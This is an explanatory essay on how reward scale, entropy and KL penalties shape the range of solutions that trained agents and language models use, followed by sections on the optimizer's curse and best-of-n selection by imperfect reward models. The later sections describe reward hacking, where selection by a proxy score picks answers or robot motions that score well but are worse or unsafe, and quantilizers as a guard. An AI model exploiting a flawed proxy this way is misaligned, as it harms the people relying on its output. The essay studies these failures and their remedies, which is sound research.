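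The bonus can lead a program to the wrong choice. Suppose turning left leads to a single action worth 1, and turning right leads to ten actions worth 0.9 each. With α at 0.1, the ten actions add a bonus of up to 0.23, so the right turn counts as 1.13 and the program prefers it. If the rewards are ten times larger, the program prefers the left turn, which counts as 10 against 9.23 for the right. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) reports a similar example in which soft actor-critic settled on the wrong action, while PPO, another common program, found the right one.

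Eysenbach and Levine show that the bonus does suit an agent that doesn't know which task it has to solve. In one of their examples, a physician keeps seeing a patient until the patient is cured. There is a 0.8 chance that only drug A will work and a 0.2 chance that only drug B will. If the physician always prescribes A, a fifth of patients are never cured. If the physician has to prescribe with the same probabilities at every visit, the best policy makes each drug's probability proportional to the square root of its chance of working. The physician then prescribes A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, and the patient needs 1.8 visits on average.

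An entropy-regularized program with α = 1 arrives at this policy if its reward for each drug is half the logarithm of the drug's chance of working. If these rewards are ten times larger, it prescribes B about once in a thousand visits, and the average number of visits needed for a cure rises to 206. The size of the rewards represents how sure the physician is about the illness, and therefore how strongly the physician prefers one drug, not how much the cure matters. The example also assumes that the physician doesn't remember which drugs have failed. A physician who started with A and switched to B if it failed would need only 1.2 visits on average.

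### The same formula from costly learning

The exp(Q/α) rule also appears in *rational inattention*, an economic theory of how people choose when learning takes effort. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) describes an agent choosing among several options with uncertain payoffs. Before choosing, the agent can learn anything it likes about the options, but each unit of information, measured as a reduction in the entropy of its beliefs, subtracts λ from its payoff. If the agent learns by asking yes-or-no questions that each subtract the same amount, the total subtracted is proportional to the number of questions it expects to ask.

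They proved that the agent should choose option i with probability

P(i) = p(i) exp(v(i)/λ) / Σ p(j) exp(v(j)/λ),

where v(i) is the option's true payoff and p(i) is how often the agent would choose it on average across all the situations it might be in. If the options look alike beforehand, the weights p(i) are equal and drop out, which leaves the robot program's rule with λ in place of α. With unequal weights, the formula resembles the rule for a program that pays a penalty for departing from a reference policy.

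Multiplying the payoffs by k is again equivalent to dividing λ by k, but for a different reason. The inattentive agent's choices look random because it stops learning before it is certain and so sometimes makes mistakes, not because it values randomness. When more is at stake, it learns more and makes fewer mistakes.

Suppose one option is worth 1.0 and another 0.9, the agent has no idea which is which, and λ is 0.1. The table compares this agent with the robot program, which has access to both values and uses α = 0.1. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

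| Payoffs multiplied by | Chance of taking the better option (both) | Entropy of the program's policy | Information the inattentive agent acquires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.998 bits | 0.002 bits |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.84 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.28 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0007 bits | 0.9993 bits |

As the stakes rise, the two agents' choices become more predictable at exactly the same rate, even though the program explores less and the inattentive agent investigates more. An observer who knows the payoffs but sees only the final choices therefore can't tell the agents apart. Because a narrow set of final choices is poor evidence of a narrow search, a researcher has to look at what the agent did before choosing.

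One way to distinguish them is to add a duplicate option. Suppose a train and a bus are equally good, and a second bus, identical except for its color, starts running. The robot program would choose each of the three a third of the time, which would raise its policy's entropy without giving it any new means. Matějka and McKay show that the inattentive agent, which knows that the buses are the same, would treat them as one option and leave the train's share unchanged. Entropy counts options with different labels separately even when they are equivalent, which is another reason why a high-entropy policy may contain few distinct means.

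The prediction that higher stakes lead to more learning also holds only if the agent can acquire more information. In some versions of the theory, the agent has a fixed capacity for information instead of a fixed penalty per unit. Multiplying the payoffs then changes nothing, because the agent already uses its full capacity. Automatic temperature tuning is the counterpart of this fixed capacity, because it holds entropy constant.

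### Which options an inattentive agent considers

An agent that learns more doesn't necessarily search more widely, since it could learn more about the same few options. In *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*, Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019) worked out which options such an agent ever chooses and called these the *consideration set*. The agent typically ignores many available options completely, even though any of them might be the best.

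In an example from a 2016 draft of the paper, one of ten options is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. The most likely option has a 22 percent chance of being the valuable one, and each of the others is 0.8 times as likely as the one before, down to 3 percent. When λ is 1, the agent considers only the three most likely options, and it has a 31 percent chance of being right whichever of them it picks. The table uses the draft's formula to extend the example to higher stakes.

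| Payoffs multiplied by | Options considered | Chance of choosing the good one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 31% |
| 2 | 6 | 49% |
| 3 | 9 | 69% |
| 4 | 10 | 86% |

Here higher stakes widen the search, as the theory predicts, and they widen it much faster than in the shop and apricot models. The agent adds less likely options as the stakes rise because finding evidence for them becomes worth the effort.

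But the set does not always grow. In another example from the draft, a safe option is worth 5.5 for certain, and each of five risky options is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing. When λ is 30, the agent takes the safe option without learning anything. When λ is lowered to 20, which is equivalent to multiplying the stakes by 1.5, the agent considers all six options. At 15 times the original stakes it considers only the five risky ones, and at 30 times it considers all six again.

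The agent goes back to taking the safe option at 30 times the original stakes, but for a different reason than at 1.5 times. At 1.5 times, it takes the safe option partly to save effort, when there is only about a 4 percent chance that all five risky options are bad. At 15 times, it learns enough to find a good risky option most of the time, but identifying the rare cases in which all five are bad isn't worth the effort. At 30 times, it is worth the effort, and the agent takes the safe option when it is nearly sure that the risky ones are worthless.

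When the options' payoffs are independent, as they are here, the agent ranks each option by the average of exp(payoff/λ). At low stakes, this is almost the same as ranking by average payoff, which puts the safe option first. At high stakes, each option's largest possible payoff dominates its average, so the risky options move ahead of the safe one, as long shots do in Weitzman's problem. When payoffs are related, ranking options individually is not enough, because an option that is poor on average may still be worth considering if it does well when the others fail.

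These results depend on measuring the cost of learning by the reduction in entropy. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that other measures lead to other formulas for the agent's choices. People may respond less to the stakes than the standard theory implies, as the online workers in the shop experiment did. *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy) lists such weak responses among the known departures from the theory and proposes more general versions that allow for them.

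## Language models trained by reward: fewer solutions, and less usual ones

Developers often improve a language model's reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Mathematics and coding suit this method because a program can tell right answers from wrong ones. The training objective often has a second term, as the robot's did, but this one rewards staying close to the original model rather than acting randomly. Increasing the rewards relative to this term concentrates the model on fewer answers and can also move it toward answers it rarely gave before.

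### The penalty for departing from the original model

The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the model before reinforcement learning. Designers want the trained model to keep much of what it already does well, such as writing grammatically, so they subtract a penalty for departing from it. The trained policy π then maximizes

E[R(y)] − β E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))],

where R(y) is the reward for answer y, β is the weight of the penalty, and both averages are over the answers that π gives. The second average is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart.

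By the same argument as for the robot's rule, the best policy makes each answer's probability proportional to

π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β).

Training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward. If the original model gave every answer equally often, the result would match the robot's rule with β as the temperature.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used the formula to work out how diverse a perfectly trained model would be. For any two answers,

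log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β.

If two answers start out equally likely and one gets 0.1 more reward, at β = 0.001, a common setting, the better answer becomes more than 2.6 × 10^43 times as likely as the other. The model would in effect never give the other answer, although it is nearly as good.

### A rare answer that earns more

In another example from GX-Chen and colleagues, a common answer gets a reward of 0.75 and a rare one gets 1.0. The original model gives the common answer about 6.7 times as often. The best policy gives the common answer more often when β is 0.15, but the rare answer more often when β is 0.10. The two are equally likely at β ≈ 0.132, where the extra reward offsets the rare answer's lower starting probability.

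As with the robot's temperature, multiplying every reward by k has the same effect as dividing β by k. The table shows this effect in the example, with β fixed at 0.5.

| Rewards multiplied by | Rare answer's share of the two |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3.8 | 50% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 20 | 99.97% |

As rewards grow, the policy first spreads more evenly over the two answers and then concentrates on the one that was originally rare. A narrow policy can therefore favor an unusual answer, but, as with Weitzman's long shots, only if that answer offers more than the usual one.

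The formula describes the result of perfect training, but real training can reward an answer only after the model has given it. The original model gives the rare answer about 0.26 percent of the time. If it writes eight answers to the question, the chance that the rare one is among them is about 2 percent. Training might therefore settle on the common answer before the rare one has ever been rewarded.

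Some training methods also cancel the effect of larger rewards. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. It then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*. If every reward becomes ten times larger, so do the difference and the standard deviation, and the result is unchanged. Other designers drop the penalty. Making all the rewards larger by the same factor then doesn't change which policy is best, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

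### When every correct answer earns the same

Checking programs usually give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The formula then doesn't change the proportions among correct answers, so training never favors the rarer ones. If the original model gives one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy, whatever β is. Both solutions become more common as wrong answers become rarer.

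Dymetman (2026) examines this case in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. Without a penalty, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that gives many different correct answers. A small penalty breaks the tie. As the penalty's weight β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the original model with its wrong answers filtered out. In Dymetman's example, the original model gives three correct answers with probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and wrong answers the other half of the time. Filtering doubles the three probabilities to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, so the correct answers stay in the same proportions.

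A real model may be unable to reproduce the filtered policy exactly. Dymetman compares two substitutes. One is correct 93 percent of the time and keeps the three solutions in their original proportions. The other is correct 98 percent of the time but gives a single solution in 88 percent of its answers. The first is much closer to the filtered policy, but the second scores higher once β falls below about 0.064. At that point, its extra 5 points of accuracy outweigh its larger penalty. Multiplying the rewards has the same effect as lowering β. So even when all correct answers get the same reward, larger rewards can favor a narrower policy if the model can't be both accurate and varied.

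GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to produce a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. They repeated the training with several values of β and several random starting points. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers. In most runs this was 1, which the original model had favored.

The published abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of diversity to the objective, regardless of the algorithm used. That holds when rewards differ, but when they are equal, the objective explains only why training doesn't correct an existing imbalance, not why training makes it worse. The runs that ended with only 2s are especially hard to explain this way, because the best policy under that objective would have kept the original preference for 1.

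### Narrowing that the objective does not require

The training process can favor common solutions even when the objective does not. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that when a simple policy climbs toward higher average reward, the probabilities of any two outcomes i and j change according to

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

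where a is how far an outcome's reward exceeds the current average. If both outcomes earn the same, a is the same for both, but the more common one has the larger p and so pulls further ahead.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.3, another with probability 0.2, and a wrong answer the rest of the time, so the correct answers start with a 60–40 split. If the model follows the equation until only 1 percent of its answers are wrong, the split becomes about 83–17. The filtered policy would have kept the original split. A penalty with a suitable β would pull the split back toward 60–40, but many designers use a very small β or none.

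Sinha and colleagues also ran an experiment on a grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training, but by the end it went to the one with more paths almost every time, even with an entropy bonus. More exploration would not have solved this, because the policy had already found the endpoint it later stopped reaching.

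This kind of narrowing can cause exploration to fail, because training has few chances to reinforce a solution that rarely appears among the sampled answers. Designers typically fix the number of samples per question at 8 or 16, and larger rewards don't increase that number. By the rule in the first section, a designer who cared more about finding the best solution should sample more answers, but the training program doesn't make that adjustment.

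d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured the loss of distinct solutions more directly than most earlier work. They built ModeBench, a set of problems with many correct solutions, and wrote programs that check each answer and identify which solution it uses. In one kind of problem, the model has to color a graph so that connected points differ. In another, it has to reach a target number by arithmetic, and different calculations count as different solutions.

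d'Aliberti and colleagues mainly measure the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. Filtering out wrong answers would not change this chance. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on five kinds of problems with three algorithms, and the chance fell in 14 of the 15 cases. The original model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way, but after training with one of the algorithms it did so for only 22. They also show mathematically that rewarding correct solutions equally does not by itself favor concentrating on a few of them, and they attribute the narrowing to training reinforcing whatever the model already does most.

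Leading models find few of the possible solutions on the same test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-coloring problems eight times each and got every answer right, but averaged only 1.16 different colorings per problem. On the Python problems, 512 attempts at each produced only one to four different solutions, although the problems had several hundred on average. These results don't show that reinforcement learning caused this, because the comparison didn't include a version of GPT-5.6 Sol from before that training. Different models tend to find different solutions, so combining answers from two models covered more solutions than either did alone.

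### Falling entropy during training

Most studies of narrowing track entropy instead of counting solutions. Entropy here is the model's uncertainty about each next token, averaged over its answers. *Entropy collapse* means that this average falls to nearly zero.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models from four families on mathematics and coding, with no penalty for departing from the reference policy. On average, 73 percent of the fall in entropy and 76 percent of the improvement in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. They found that performance R and entropy H closely followed the curve

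R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. Setting H to zero gives a ceiling of b − a. For one family of models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted performance over the next 200 to within about 1 percentage point.

According to Cui and colleagues, entropy falls because the tokens rewarded early in training tend to be ones the model already considers likely. Reinforcing a likely token makes the model more certain, while reinforcing an unlikely one makes it less certain. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly finds that the fall comes mainly from tokens in better-than-average answers, and that the variety of the training data also affects entropy.

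The fitted curve doesn't show that low entropy stops a model from improving. A model that learns the right answers will become more certain of them, and its progress may slow because the remaining questions are too hard. Cui and colleagues note that other training setups have produced different patterns.

As in the robot's case, entropy is a poor measure of how many means a model uses. If a model chooses between two methods with equal probability and then writes 1,000 completely predictable tokens, it uses two means, but its average entropy is only about 0.001 bits per token.

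How much entropy a model loses also depends on technical details of training. Petrenko and colleagues found that training with GRPO removed nearly 90 percent of the model's entropy, while an algorithm that updated the model only once per fresh batch of answers removed considerably less. They also traced part of the loss to rounding. Many algorithms limit how much a token's probability can change between the old model and the new one. Low-precision numbers make increases look larger than they are, so rare tokens reach the upper limit too soon. When the researchers corrected this and trained in a more precise number format, entropy under one algorithm rose instead of collapsing. Rounding, rather than the algorithms, may therefore explain some of the collapse that earlier studies reported.

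Training on fresh answers does not always prevent entropy collapse. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also updated a model only once per batch, but the model's entropy fell from about 0.25 to almost zero, mostly in the first 50 steps. This may be because their model already specialized in mathematics. Petrenko and colleagues' theory implies that entropy falls fastest when the original model already gives high probability to the answers that earn rewards.

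### One attempt and many

Training can make a model more accurate while reducing the range of problems it can solve. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose a model solves one problem 30 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time, and training changes these rates to 90 percent and zero. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16 to 45 percent. With 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

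Dymetman cites several studies in which the trained model does better than the original with one attempt but worse with many. Some researchers have taken this as evidence that reinforcement learning only makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes that conclusion. It argues that most training updates go to problems the model can already solve, and that these updates narrow the policy without extending what it can do. In its experiments, training only on problems with no observed successes raised the rate of success within 256 attempts above the original model's level on difficult tests. The easier the training problems, the more this success rate fell. An overall decline can therefore hide new abilities, because losses on some problems can outweigh gains on others.

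In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) report that narrowing can eventually hurt single attempts as well. They define a strategy as a group of solutions that training tends to strengthen or weaken together. They found that these groups roughly match what people would call different methods. With five standard training methods, accuracy rose at first but later dropped abruptly in many runs. They attribute the drop to competition between strategies, which leaves the model with too few strategies to handle varied problems.

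They also prove that if the best strategy's reward exceeds the second best's by enough relative to β, the best policy puts nearly all its probability on one strategy. This holds for the usual KL penalty and for a common alternative. A penalty that preserves several strategies at one reward scale may therefore fail to do so at a larger one.

### Keeping more solutions

Different causes of narrowing need different remedies. If the objective favors a single answer, the designer has to change the rewards or the penalty. If training eliminates solutions that would remain under the objective, the designer can change the updates. If the model never generates a good solution, its attempts need to be more varied.

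GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards by giving good answers a bonus that is larger for answers that are rarer in the original model. The bonus exactly offsets the original model's tendency to produce some good answers more often than others, so the best policy produces all good answers with equal probability. With this bonus, many runs on the number task produced 1s and 2s in nearly equal proportions.

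Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by how often that outcome appears in the group of sampled answers. This removes the advantage that common outcomes have, but the frequencies are only estimates. On one task, the method found between 18 and 44 percent of the valid answers, depending on the group size and the limit they placed on the adjustment.

d'Aliberti and colleagues instead save one example of every correct solution the model finds, and keep training on all of the saved examples equally. A solution that has become rare in new samples therefore still receives reinforcement. Across five kinds of problems and three sizes of model, this improved both accuracy and diversity.

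Huang and colleagues encourage different attempts from the start. Another model writes four hints for each problem, each naming a different method, and the training objective keeps any one method from gaining much faster than the others. The hints alone made little difference, which suggests that in this case keeping strategies was harder than finding them.

Cui and colleagues penalize the tokens whose updates would reduce entropy most, without changing the rewards. According to *Recipe* (2025), the verl training library's guide to using the method, entropy stayed more than ten times as high as in ordinary training.

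The table gives one result for each of four methods.

| Researchers | Measure | Ordinary training | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GX-Chen and colleagues | Distinct kinds of reply to a chat prompt | 3.96 | 4.62 |
| Sinha and colleagues | Share of valid causal graphs found | 16% | 44% |
| Huang and colleagues | Accuracy on a 2026 mathematics competition | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| Cui and colleagues | Average score on seven mathematics tests | 45.8% | 52.2% |

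The first difference is less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The competition in the third row has only 30 problems, so the improvement amounts to about four of them. But Huang and colleagues' method also raised the rate of success within 128 attempts by 32.6 percentage points on the same competition. That would be surprising if the method had made the model more accurate only by narrowing its range of solutions.

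Keeping entropy high may also help a model learn another task later. Petrenko and colleagues trained models on competition mathematics and then on tasks that required software tools, and also in the reverse order. In both orders, models first trained with GRPO did much worse on the second task than those whose training had preserved entropy. The low-entropy models were less able to explore when the task changed.

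*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes the opposite failure, in which entropy rises too high and the model becomes too random for training to isolate the choices that led to success. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, therefore vary during training the limits on how much probabilities can change. One of their schedules encourages entropy to rise and then lets it fall, so the model explores before settling on good answers.

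### Training rewards and stated stakes

Telling a model that the stakes are high differs from giving it a large reward in training. The training program uses the reward in its calculations, but the model doesn't receive it as input. A user who writes that a patient's life depends on the answer changes the model's input but not R or β, which affected the model only during training. So the result that larger rewards narrow a policy doesn't imply that such a message will narrow the model's search.

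Training could create a connection between the two. Suppose designers gave 10 points for correct answers to questions marked "urgent" and 1 point for other correct answers, with the same β throughout. The formula applies to each question separately, so the best policy would be narrower for the urgent questions wherever correct answers earned different rewards for quality. The model could then learn to respond to the word "urgent" itself. GRPO would remove most of this difference because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If every correct answer earns 1, as in most of the experiments above, the rewards don't distinguish important questions from trivial ones.

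Training does affect the range of solutions the model starts from when it reads such a message. A model that has nearly lost a method is less likely to use it, whatever the user says about the stakes. Huang and colleagues found that late in training, even prompts designed to bring out different strategies became less effective. If a model still has several methods available, a message about high stakes might lead it to compare more of them, or only to check its usual method more carefully. To find out, a researcher could give one trained model the same problems with and without the message, and count the distinct methods it considers in its reasoning and uses in its final answers.

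## Picking the best of many candidates by an imperfect score

Finding more means is useful only if the agent can tell which is best. It usually ranks them by a *proxy score*, an imperfect measure of their value, such as a forecast, a test result or a rating from another program. The more candidates it ranks, the more the top candidate's position is likely to be due to an error in the score. Wide search is usually still worthwhile, but it can backfire if the agent takes the scores at face value.

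### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a firm estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the firm should expect disappointment even if each estimate is right on average, because picking the highest estimate favors projects the firm has overestimated.

Ben-Haim (2019) proves in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that the winning project's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the project that is truly best, and its true value is no higher than that project's. The winner is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the best project, whose overestimate averages zero.

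The size of the curse is easiest to calculate when all the projects are equally good and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The highest of n estimates is below x only if all n are, so the probability that it is below x is F(x)^n, where F(x) is the probability that a single estimate is below x. On average, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85s for three projects, 1.54s for ten and 2.51s for a hundred.

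When the projects differ in true value, the highest estimate more often belongs to the best one. With three projects whose true values are s apart, the firm picks the best one 73 percent of the time and overestimates the winner by 0.54s on average. The original paper gave this overestimate as only 0.22s, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the mistake to their simulation. The curse is also weaker when the estimates share an error. If a company overestimates the oil in a field, for example, all its plans for developing the field look better than they are, but no plan gains an advantage over the others.

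### Disappointment is not the same as loss

An agent can be disappointed with its choice and still be better off for having searched. Suppose the candidates' true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors in their scores follow another with the same standard deviation.

| Candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
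| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Half of the winner's apparent advantage is error, no matter how many candidates there are. As the number of candidates grows, the gap between the winner's score and its value widens, but its value also rises.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent believed before making it. If true values have mean m and variance σ², and errors have variance s², the corrected estimate for a score V is

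m + (V − m) × σ²/(σ² + s²).

In the example, this halves every score. The agent doesn't need a further correction for having picked the highest-scoring of many candidates. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proves that selection leaves the corrected belief about a candidate unchanged if the agent's prior beliefs are accurate.

When all errors are equally large, the correction doesn't change which candidate scores highest, but it changes whether the agent should adopt that candidate. Suppose the agent already has a means worth exactly 1.5 and examines ten candidates. If it switches whenever the best score is above 1.5, it ends up 0.21 worse off on average than if it had never searched. If it halves the scores first, it switches only when the best original score is above 3, and ends up 0.04 better off on average. With a hundred candidates, it gains 0.27 on average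 without halving the scores and 0.30 with halving.

### When more candidates make the choice worse

The correction changes the ranking when some scores are less reliable than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. The other nine each contain 45 coins, but their labels may be wrong by up to 19 in either direction, and the highest is 60. An agent that trusts the labels takes the box labelled 60 and gets 45 coins. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal explains that a charity can likewise rank above a better one just because its estimate is more uncertain.

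This matters for wide searches because an agent usually knows more about familiar means than unusual ones. Suppose it has ten familiar candidates, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and adds ninety unusual ones, whose errors have a standard deviation of 3. True values vary as before. If the agent picks the top scorer, it gets 1.38 on average from the familiar candidates alone, but only 0.78 from all hundred, where the top scorer is almost always an unusual one. If it first corrected each score for that score's likely error, it would get about 1.4 from all hundred, slightly more than from the familiar ones alone.

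Weitzman's rule favors uncertain boxes, but in his model opening a box reveals exactly what it contains. Uncertainty about a means is a reason to examine it if the examination will resolve that uncertainty, but any uncertainty that remains afterward is a reason to discount its score.

Rare but very large errors cause a different problem. Suppose scores are exactly right except that one candidate in a thousand scores 10 but is worth nothing. Such a candidate might be a plan that meets its target by breaking a rule the score doesn't cover.

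| Candidates | Chance that at least one is a fluke | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | almost 0 |

Shrinking every score by the same proportion leaves the fluke on top. An agent that knew about flukes would reject any score near 10, since a genuine candidate almost never scores above 5, and would then benefit from every additional candidate. But the agent has to know how likely its different errors are. Ben-Haim asks where an agent is supposed to get these probabilities, and several readers of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* raise the same objection.

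An agent that doesn't know about the flukes does worse when the stakes are higher. If each candidate takes the same resources to examine and the agent decides in advance how many to examine, raising the stakes about 150-fold would lead it to examine 10,000 candidates instead of 100. It would expect a better result and almost certainly end up with a fluke. The agent overestimates V in the rule kV > c, and a larger k makes it act on that mistake more often.

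### Best-of-n sampling

*Best-of-n sampling* with language models is a practical test. A model writes n answers to a question, a second program scores them, and the user receives only the answer with the highest score. The second program is often a *reward model*, which researchers train on pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. n roughly measures how broad the search is.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as n grows. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of those comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A smaller model then picked the answer it scored highest out of n, and the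 large model's score for that answer was taken as its true score.

As n increased, the true score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the true score with

R = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d² is the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The formula was chosen using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for values up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true score fell only after more selection.

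Under the formula, the true score peaks when d = α/(2β) and then declines slowly, because d grows very slowly with n. If the peak is at n = 1,000, sampling 60,000 answers would lose only about 9 percent of the improvement. A user who samples somewhat too many answers therefore mostly wastes computation.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to selection pushing answers outside the range of the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, for example, the model may keep rewarding length when extra length no longer helps. They also prove that if true scores and independent errors both follow bell curves, a higher proxy score always means a higher true score on average, as in the first table above, so such errors can't explain the decline.

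### Newer reward models and robots

Later work confirms that the true score can fall, but not that it must. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that the average true score changes direction at most once as n grows. They call their theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", but it allows the true score to rise throughout even when the reward model has errors. The score may also fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

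Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much selection by a reward model can improve answers, given the amount of data used to train it. A model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true scores. The researchers trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to pick from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. The highest true score they could reach grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data added less than the one before. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on log M fitted almost as well, but curves based on M or √M fitted much worse.

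In their mathematical model, the improvement over an average answer is at most

σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers' quality and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The agent has learned nothing about the rest, so it can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. Sampling more answers can't raise this limit. A user with more at stake may therefore need a better reward model as well as a larger n, much as the apricot buyers needed to sample each supplier more often as well as visit more suppliers. Scoring the same answers again with the same reward model would not help, because it would repeat its errors.

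In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to a simulated robot. Its control program proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, a simulator predicted the outcome of each, and the robot carried out the one with the highest score for progress and safety. The researchers ran 60 tasks ten times each, with either an accurate simulator or one of three faulty ones.

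| Simulator | Sequences compared | Tasks completed safely | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Accurate | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Faulty (average of three) | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

So even with a faulty simulator, the wider search did slightly better overall than no search. Some tasks went much worse. When the robot had to hand over a can of soda, its success rate fell from 50 to 10 percent as the number of sequences rose from 5 to 75. But Khattar and colleagues chose this task to illustrate the problem, and each of its rates comes from only ten runs.

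Their analysis of unsafe choices is stronger evidence. They let the robot choose only among sequences that one faulty simulator predicted to be safe. The number of decisions in which it chose an unsafe sequence still rose from 95 with 5 sequences to 161 with 75. No rule that relies on the same predictions could have prevented these choices, because the simulator had wrongly predicted that the sequences were safe.

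One remedy is to pick a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. This raised the rate of safe completion by more than 4 percentage points with two of the three faulty simulators, to 53.0 and 52.2 percent, but made little difference with the third. Khalaf and colleagues use a similar method for language models, and also choose n by comparing proxy scores with true scores on a set of examples. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead corrects a reward model's scores pessimistically, without retraining the model.

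### Choosing at random from the top fraction

In *Quantilizers* (2016), the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit selection that comes with a guarantee. A *quantilizer* starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take in the same situation. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, with the same relative probabilities as before.

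Let P(a) be the ordinary probability of action a. The quantilizer's probability of taking a is at most P(a)/q, because it discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up the rest by 1/q. If h(a) is the harm that a does, which is never negative, then the quantilizer's expected harm is at most

Σ (P(a)/q) h(a) = (1/q) Σ P(a) h(a),

which is the expected harm of an ordinary action divided by q. If ordinary actions do an expected harm of 0.001 and q is 0.01, the expected harm is at most 0.1. The designer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful. No other rule that keeps every action's probability to at most P(a)/q achieves a higher average score, because the quantilizer gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows.

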